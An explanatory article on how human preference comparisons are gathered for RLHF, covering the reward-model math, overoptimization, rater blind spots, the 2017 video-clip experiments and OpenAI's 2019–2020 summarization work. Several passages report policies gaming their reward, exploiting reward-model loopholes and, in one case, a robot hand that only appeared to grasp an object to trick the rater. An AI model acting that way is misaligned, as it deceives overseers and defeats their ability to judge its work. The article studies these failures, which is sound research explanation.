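# Human preference collection for RLHF: how comparisons are gathered and what raters outside deployment miss

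## What a comparison records and how it trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. A person called a rater looks at two or more outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Each judgment that one output is better than another is a comparison. Developers collect thousands of comparisons, train a second model to predict which output raters will choose, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

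*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. The method became widely known after OpenAI used it for ChatGPT. As of 2026, it is one of several training stages. *The RLHF Book*, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, lists it beside imitation of well-written answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Comparisons are still used for qualities that no program can easily verify, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story.

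### Why people choose between outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that turns the system's behavior into a number for it to maximize. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano and colleagues point out that it is not clear what the formula would be for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version often produces a robot that maximizes the formula without doing what its designer wanted.

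Text has the same problem. ROUGE is a formula that scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a summary written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the summary in a pair with the higher ROUGE score was also the one human raters preferred. For summaries from models trained only by imitation, the two agreed about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, which raters liked better, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

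People can often recognize good work that they could not produce, which is a reason to ask them for comparisons rather than demonstrations. Nobody can easily show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to move, for example. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Scoring answers out of ten is difficult for a different reason, because the rater has to keep the scale consistent from one answer to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains" and equally useful for learning. This finding is fairly modest, but common practice has followed it.

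### From prompts to a trained policy

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next action or, in a language model, the next piece of text. The sequence below became standard for language models with OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in full. The sequence starts from a model that has already learned to answer requests by imitating answers that people wrote.

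1. Developers sample prompts, the texts to which the model must reply.
2. The policy generates two or more responses to each prompt.
3. Raters read the responses and choose between them.
4. Developers fit a reward model to the choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher scores, minus a charge for drifting away from the starting model.
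6. Developers generate new responses from the improved policy, send them to raters and go round again.

Stiennon and colleagues print a typical comparison. A 20-year-old tells a Reddit forum that he has his first ever date the next day and asks for tips. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach. One machine-written summary includes the first date, the cycling and his nerves. Another leaves those out but includes the fact that he met her a few days ago. The rater reads the post and both summaries, then picks one of the summaries.

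The reward model exists to replace raters in the fifth step, where the algorithm needs a score for every output the policy tries. Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person supply those scores for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of response that raters compared, developers prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons of outputs from the current model or a closely related one.

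The charge for drifting is the KL penalty. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the algorithm maximizes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it. Developers set $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely to write a certain response, the charge is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30, and the response has to earn at least that much extra score to be worth the change. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into a single type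 of answer, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model has had some training.

### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices and the algorithm needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score and makes the chance of choosing response A over response B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

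$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that is large when the reward model predicted badly. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it from the formula above. For each comparison it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

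$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first beach summary 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the rater chooses the first, the loss is −log 0.73, which is 0.31. If the rater chooses the second, the loss is −log 0.27, which is 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and the adjustment is larger if the rater chose the second summary, which the model had rated less likely.

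If 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 choose the first summary, a score difference of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58. A difference of 0 would give 0.69 and a difference of 3 would give 0.86, so fitting settles at about 1. (In practice, often only one rater judges each pair, and the reward model has to pool what it learns across similar pairs.) The difference in scores therefore reflects how reliably raters choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. A spelling mistake that everybody notices can produce a larger difference than a factual error that most people miss.

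Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices or the losses. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also differ by 1, so they also predict 73% and produce the same two losses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted choices. So the comparisons don't determine how a poem's score should compare with the score of an answer about tax. This doesn't harm the training step, because the best policy under the KL penalty also stays the same. But the scores have no absolute meaning, so developers set the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers their raters had written.

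### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison does not record the reason for the choice. The rater who picked the first beach summary may have liked the detail about the first date, or the nerves, or just the extra length. Stiennon and colleagues found signs that their reward model confused length with quality. They had raters make small edits that improved summaries, then looked at the edits that also shortened them. Human evaluators preferred these improved versions 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored them higher only 62.6% of the time. In the training comparisons, the chosen summaries had presumably tended to be both longer and better, and a choice alone doesn't show which of the two the rater was responding to.

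Some developers do ask raters for reasons. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues had raters justify each choice in a sentence or two. The loss above doesn't use these explanations, though, and many datasets don't include any. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses a language model to guess why people chose as they did in a set of 33,000 conversations. The strength of a preference is often lost too. Lambert notes that even where raters mark their choice on an eight-point scale, developers have reduced the answer to a binary signal before training.

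A comparison also doesn't record which reader the rater had in mind. The score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the response. If half the raters picture a beginner and choose the simple explanation, while the other half picture a specialist and choose the technical one, the best-fitting difference in scores is zero. The reward model then gives both explanations the same score, whoever is reading, even though the simple one is better for beginners and the technical one is better for specialists.

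A comparison also does not show whether either response was good. Two wrong answers, one slightly less wrong, can produce the same label as a good answer and an excellent one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this the problem of choosing the "least bad" option and propose letting raters reject every response. Rejection gets a score of zero, so a positive score means that raters would be more likely to choose a response than to reject it. In their tests, a system that could withhold its answer when no response scored high enough accepted 70% fewer unacceptable responses than one that always returned its top scorer. HelpSteer3-Preference lets raters select "Neither response is valid", but Wang and colleagues drop any item for which even one rater selected it. This makes the comparisons cleaner but discards the only direct evidence that both answers failed.

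### Overoptimization

The reward model is an estimate, so training pushes the policy toward whatever it rates highly, including outputs it overrates. Overoptimization means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality stops improving. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced it by training a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, then asking raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse while the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were inversely related to raters' preferences.

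Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy does earn higher scores, on new prompts as well as old, but the score was not quite the right target. His examples are long, confident answers that help nobody, and rare words repeated because they trigger a quirk in the reward model.

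Measuring the effect with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them. A large reward model played the part of the raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, policies trained against the smaller models, and the large one supplied the "true" score throughout. That true score rose and then fell along a regular curve. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

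$$d\,(a - b \log d)$$

under reinforcement learning, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models gave a smaller $b$, and so a later and gentler decline. The paper explains the decline with answer length. If longer answers were always better among the training examples, the reward model scores length itself, and the policy goes on adding words after they have stopped helping. The KL penalty did less than one might hope. It acted like stopping the training early, with no measurable gain in true quality for a given distance from the start, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

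More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that in a simplified model of the problem, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, letting the policy drift further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 machine-labelled comparisons.

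Some developers train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, applies the same Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in place of the score. Training then directly makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

### What a detached rater lacks

In both of these scaling studies, a large reward model defined what counted as good and supplied the labels. Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the labels in some experiments, but neither study used labels that consistently favoured the worse response. Human raters introduce a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues say their experiments do not capture. They give the example of a rater who picks an option that only appears to match the intent. More labels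 of the same sort would not help, because a model trained on a larger dataset would just predict the same mistaken choices more accurately. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same choices.

Much of this second gap comes from the rater's position. A detached rater is someone who is not the user, does not know where the output will be used and does not see its effects. Many of the people developers pay to compare responses work in roughly this position, and they lack three things that would be relevant to their choice.

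Raters don't know the user or the setting. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had to infer what the user intended from the prompt alone, and could not see the context in which a response would appear.

Raters often lack a way to check the answer. Those working on HelpSteer3-Preference could search the internet to verify claims, which may confirm a date or a name but will not show whether a long program works.

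Raters also don't see the results of a response, because they choose by reading, before anyone has acted on it. Early in the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to mark outputs that were "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

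## Deciding what raters compare: video clips in the 2017 experiments

Raters in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues had an easier job than people who compare a chatbot's answers. They watched two short videos of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the one that showed better behavior.

Researchers had already tried learning from such choices on smaller problems. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had a learning system demonstrate a whole attempt at a task, and an expert ranked it against the best attempt so far. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small test problems, including driving an underpowered car up a hill. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short excerpts instead of whole attempts because they thought excerpts were easier for an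 expert to assess. But their expert was a program that already knew the right behavior.

Christiano and colleagues kept the short excerpts and showed them to real people. They also dropped Wilson's requirement that both excerpts start from the same situation, because it requires a simulator that can start from any situation on demand. They estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time.

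### Two clips and four buttons

Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. Below the pair were four buttons, which Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, show for the game Qbert: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, and can't tell. Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a description of the task, one or two sentences long, and then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, taking three to five seconds over each. (OpenAI later released code for a similar web page, described in OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*.)

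The researchers recorded a vote for the left clip as 1 for left and 0 for right. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each, which trains the reward model toward equal scores for the two clips. They left "can't tell" answers out of the database.

The main instruction was to "select the one in which better things happen". For Pong, that meant knocking the ball past the opponent and not letting it past your paddle. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Atari raters also had to play the game for five minutes before starting, because it is often hard to tell what a game is about from a clip of a second or two.

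Raters had to judge only what happened in each clip, ignoring whether one player had more lives left or had reached a later level. This rule made clips from different situations comparable and matched how the reward model used the answers. The model scored each moment of a clip and added up the scores, so nothing before or after the clip counted. The Bradley-Terry formula then turned the difference between the two clips' totals into a predicted choice. The reinforcement learning algorithm accounted for later consequences by finding actions that would lead to high-scoring moments.

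People don't naturally judge clips by adding up what happens inside each one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding toward the wall but has not hit it yet, and the other avoids a crash but gets a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so adding up favors the first, though most people would presumably pick the second.

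To test this, they taught 50 people a simple delivery game, in which a van crosses a grid to its destination and must not hit a sheep, and collected 1,812 preferences between short clips of driving. Even when the difference in reward between two clips was the same, people's choices varied with how much each van's position had improved or worsened. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 on these choices. A model that makes the usual assumption, that people add up the reward within each clip, had a loss of 0.62. A model based on regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible driving from the same starting point, had a loss of 0.57.

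So the usual assumption is useful but incomplete, and researchers still argue about what should replace it. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a middle position, in which raters can guess from the clip what the current policy will do next but don't need to know the best possible play. Knox and colleagues suspect that rater training and interface design can also change how people judge. If they are right, the 2017 rule about judging only visible events helped make the formula fit.

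### Comparisons, scores and single frames

The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than they gave scores. They report noticing this but give no measurement of it. To measure whether comparisons carry enough information, they replaced the raters with a program that knew the true reward, and had it supply either comparisons or the exact total reward for each clip.

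On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, even though the scores were perfect. This is probably because rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, which makes them hard for a network to predict. With comparisons, the network only has to predict which clip has the larger total. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. These results don't show whether people are better at comparing than at scoring, because the scores came from a program that was never inconsistent.

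Comparisons lose information about the size of the difference between rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a direct follow-up, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data also includes pairs that link 11 and 100 through rewards in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, their comparisons failed to convey how much more it was worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies.

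The 2017 experiments used clips instead of still frames mostly to make better use of raters' time. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length, and Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips in that range. Longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Single frames did badly in the robot tests, and matching the clips' results would have taken many more comparisons.

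### Allowing for careless answers

The plain Bradley-Terry formula treats mistakes as rare when one option is far better. If the difference in scores is 10, the formula gives the worse clip about 1 chance in 22,000 of being chosen. But a rater who looks away or hits the wrong key can make a mistake on any pair, however obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. With $P$ for the formula's prediction, the adjusted prediction is

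$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

because half of the random answers will favor each clip. In the earlier example, where a difference of 1 gave a 73% chance, the adjusted chance is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%.

The adjustment makes little difference to close calls like this one but a lot to obvious ones. If a rater picks the clip that scores 10 points lower, the ordinary loss is about 10. Under the adjusted formula, any choice has at least a 5% chance, so the loss can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3. A mistaken click can therefore distort the reward model much less. The system in *Programming by Feedback* (Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues, 2014) already allowed for the user's limited competence.

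The 10% rate of random answers was an assumption, but later evidence suggests it was about right or slightly low. A random answer is correct half the time, so 10% random answers means about 5% wrong ones. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human raters mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. They then added errors at various rates to machine-made labels. Errors at the human rate did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player rarely scores and most pairs of clips therefore give the reward model little information.

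This kind of adjustment deals only with errors that are equally likely on every pair. It doesn't help when raters reliably prefer the wrong clip.

### Choosing which clips to show

Raters waste time on pairs of clips if the reward model can already predict their choice. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, had all three models predict the rater's choice, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

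There was some reason to expect that selecting queries by disagreement would work. On the hill-climbing car, Wilson and colleagues had needed more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by a related but slower method. But on two of their four problems, choosing queries carefully had barely helped. The 2017 results were no better, and on some tasks selection by disagreement did worse than random selection. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation to estimating how useful each answer would be, which is what they wanted to do. Reward models may also disagree most about strange clips that raters find just as hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain over random selection either, and dropped the method because it slowed down their reward model.

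Researchers have also tested ways of selecting comparisons for language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, and then pairs of responses to which it implicitly gave very different scores. This method improved on random selection little or not at all, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent the large losses of general ability that one small model sometimes suffered during training. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports gains from a different selection method, measured by how well the resulting reward model picks the best of eight responses.

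These two results don't directly conflict, since Oh and colleagues tested one method and measured the trained policy instead of the reward model. They also used labels from other AI models and trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Careful selection could still be worthwhile when each label takes an expert an hour, but the evidence favors random selection for labels that take a few seconds.

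### What the labels achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did noticeably better than the same number of labels from the program, apparently because the researchers had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which gave it a useful intermediate goal. But the human results all come from single runs, and one of the authors labeled the clips for two tasks because time was short.

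The seven Atari games were harder. Raters gave 5,500 labels per game, and the policies improved substantially on most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels usually worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to rater mistakes, disagreement between contractors, or bursts of labeling that covered only a narrow part of the game. In the driving game Enduro, training on human labels beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score. That algorithm seldom overtook a car by chance, so it had little to learn from, whereas raters rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

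Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks, and the policy trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought short clips of this game might be confusing. The follow-up study partly supports this. Over 25 steps, the length of a clip, the rewards from a model trained on human labels did not show whether the player had changed one block or two. Over 1,000 steps, the model's total rewards matched the real score well. The policy trained with this reward model, which also learned from expert play, did about as well as one trained on the program's labels. Confusing clips may therefore have slowed learning in 2017, but they don't make it impossible to teach a policy the game.

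The best-known result is for a task with no official score. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. With 800 comparisons, the researchers taught another robot to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught a car in Enduro to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

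The researchers thought labels were already cheap enough that reducing their number further would gain them little. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. The labour estimate is low because it leaves out recruiting, the five minutes of play and any failed experiments, and assumes 1,000 labels an hour. At the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, the same labels would cost about $48. The original estimate also assumes a task that an untrained person can judge in four seconds. Leike and colleagues, who included three of the paper's authors, wrote that several thousand pairs would be too many for real-world problems.

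### Why the labels had to keep coming

In the main experiments, raters worked while the policy was training. They first compared clips of a policy acting at random (500 comparisons on Atari), then received new pairs at a gradually falling rate. On Atari, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old behavior wouldn't outweigh new behavior.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start, again using the program in place of raters. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't win them, so the rally repeated the same pattern forever. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong mostly loses points, so the early clips presumably contained many examples of losing and few of winning. Long rallies were also rare in those clips, which left the reward model with little data for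 estimating their value. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this conclusion by training new policies against frozen reward models from successful runs. In three of nine games, the new policies found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. This is the overoptimization described earlier. When labelling continued, the loopholes didn't last, because raters could mark the behavior as bad soon after it appeared. The feedback didn't have to be instant, since new labels arrived about every six hours in the runs with human raters.

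A reward model that trains one policy well can still make later policies worse. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied this with a simulated running robot in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They kept the number of comparisons fixed but let the first policy train for longer between rounds of labelling. This improved the first policy but worsened new policies trained from scratch on the same reward model. With the longer training, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy stages that a new policy has to get through. Averaging five reward models removed the problem in a small grid world, though McKinney and colleagues don't claim that this would work at a larger scale.

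These results help explain why developers prefer on-policy data. Raters' schedules matter too. When one contractor on the Hopper task departed from the usual labelling schedule, the robot's progress became visibly irregular.

### How much these raters could see

The contractors had no stake in the outcome, but they were missing much less information than the detached raters described earlier. They didn't have to guess a user's wishes or imagine the setting, because the instructions stated the goal and the game was the whole setting. A clip often showed both the action and its result, such as the ball going past the paddle. The researchers could also check the finished policy against the game's real score, but a chatbot's advice has no such score.

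For the backflip and the other new behaviors, the researchers compared the clips themselves, so the raters had also chosen the goal. The backflip, the study's most famous result, is therefore weak evidence about what hired raters with no part in choosing the goal can teach.

Even in these simple worlds, raters could not see everything that mattered. The standard robot tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters can't see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it means that human labels nearly matched the true reward only after the researchers had limited that reward to what raters could see. A real robot that strains its joints would still waste energy and wear out. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem, that some policies learn to trick the rater, as with a robot hand that only appeared to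 grasp an object.

Raters also couldn't see what their choices would lead to. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same instruction to judge only visible outcomes, but the contractors still tried to encourage habits that looked promising. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which don't lower the real score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. They also favored clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped policies in repetitive movements that made no progress. A 1.7-second clip was too short to show the repetition.

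## Hiring and training raters: the summarization experiments of 2019 and 2020

Judging a summary takes longer than judging a two-second clip of Pong, because the rater has to read the original text and the summaries and decide which faults matter most. Two OpenAI projects, published a year apart, each collected about 60,000 such judgments on Reddit posts. In the first, an outside vendor managed the raters, and the model learned to copy text from the posts. In the second, the researchers trained and supervised the raters themselves, and the raters' choices matched the researchers' much more closely. The models and the training method also changed between the projects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of managing raters differently.

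### Hiring through a vendor

The first project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or Reddit posts. The Reddit posts came with short summaries by their writers, labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), which the researchers could compare with the model's summaries.

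Raters picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two, because they could then make more use of the time they had spent reading the original. The reward model's predicted chance that a rater picks text $b$ extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

If one text scores 1 and the other three score 0, its predicted chance of being chosen is 48%, compared with 73% against a single text that scores 0. The choice shows that the rater preferred that text to the other three, but not how those three rank.

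The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10. Good raters often used the scale differently from each other, and their scores drifted as the policy changed. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

Scale AI, a company that supplies human labels for machine learning, ran the collection. The researchers gave it written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, who labeled a large set of examples. It took the examples on which several of these raters agreed and mixed them, as test questions, with the real questions it sent to freelancers. Scale estimated each freelancer's reliability from the answers and removed those who did badly.

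The test questions used text from the original GPT-2, so they looked less and less like the real questions as the policy changed. They also mainly measured agreement with the trusted raters, so freelancers who took the same shortcuts as those raters would pass. Scale only sometimes checked labels against the researchers' own.

For the two style tasks, training on 20,000 labels did no better than training on 5,000. Raters preferred text from the model trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's text 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. In the sentiment task, they also preferred the trained model's text 77% of the time to text from a model trained using an automatic classifier of product reviews.

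But the raters often disagreed with the researchers. Two of the paper's authors picked the same text out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The paper is inconsistent about how often raters agreed with authors. Its main text gives 38% on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, while its appendix gives 44% and 38% and lists the main text's figures as agreement between pairs of raters. In both versions, the raters usually picked a different text from the one an author picked.

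### How the summarizer learned to copy

The main summarization models each learned from 60,000 labels. Raters preferred their summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

The models did choose which sentences to copy. The Reddit model copied a post's first three words in 28% of cases, but almost never when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, though, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned to reward anything but copying. Raters slightly preferred a simpler program that always copied the first three sentences, choosing it over the trained models for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

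Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to mark down information that wasn't in the source, and didn't mention copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries produced 8 and 19 accurate ones, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences wrongly. The original GPT-2 copied some of the time and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

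This doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the authors considered accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The second explanation is that raters were saving time, because checking that a sentence comes from the article is much quicker than judging what a summary includes and leaves out. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". The authors inferred this from the results and don't report asking raters for their reasons.

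The second project later found an explanation for part of the news result. Its raters, whom the researchers supervised closely, also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the copied sentences scored at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably.

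The shortcut explanation fits the Reddit result better. In 2019, the first three sentences of a post beat the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020, simple copying did badly with raters on Reddit posts. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 2020 project removed very short and very long human-written summaries from its data. The 2019 data still contained one that reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and even a careful rater might prefer three copied sentences to that.

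### Why online collection hid the problem

For the main summarization models, the researchers collected labels online, meaning continuously during training. The policy produced new summaries, raters judged them, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. They wanted labels fastest at the beginning, so by the halfway point they had collected three-quarters of the labels due after training began. Training paused whenever labels fell behind schedule, so raters had to answer quickly, typically within about 30 minutes according to OpenAI.

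This left little time to check the answers. Scale assessed freelancers while they worked, so by the time it identified a poor one, some of their labels might already have trained the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. Careless freelancers were also hard to identify because the task was difficult. If two authors doing their best disagree 40% of the time, a few odd choices don't show that a freelancer is careless.

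The measures of progress couldn't reveal the problem either. During training, raters compared the policy's summaries with the original model's, so if they favored copying, measured quality rose as the model copied more. The final evaluation also used Scale's raters and the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous" because such an evaluation can show that the model satisfied the raters but not whether the raters valued the right things.

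Raters also had no way to warn the researchers when training went wrong. In one sentiment run, a coding error reversed both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind raters scored lowest. The instructions told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like the cord on Toyota's production lines, so that any rater could stop the process.

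The researchers put up with these difficulties because online collection seemed to produce better summaries. They also trained a Reddit model offline, using only labels on the original GPT-2's summaries. Raters preferred the online model 71% of the time according to the paper's text, but 64% according to its results table. The offline model's summaries were often inaccurate, which is consistent with the failure in Pong when labels were collected only early in training. But the size of the benefit is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. For example, the Reddit model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. On the style tasks, online and offline collection worked equally well.

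For future work, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in large batches and training the policy between batches with the reward model fixed. Raters would still see what the policy had learned to do, but researchers would not need their answers within half an hour.

They also suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction. This would make careless raters easier to spot, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still accept that the other has found a real one.

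### Training raters to match researchers

In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches and changed how they managed raters. They defined the goal as short summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, so a good rater was one who chose as the researchers would.

OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early raters, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. This gave raters less reason to rush, although new ones still had to meet a minimum speed.

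New raters started with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough moved on to the main work, where 10–20% of their questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these questions to measure agreement and showed raters where they had differed. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements by video call. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

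The task also made it harder to take shortcuts. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style.

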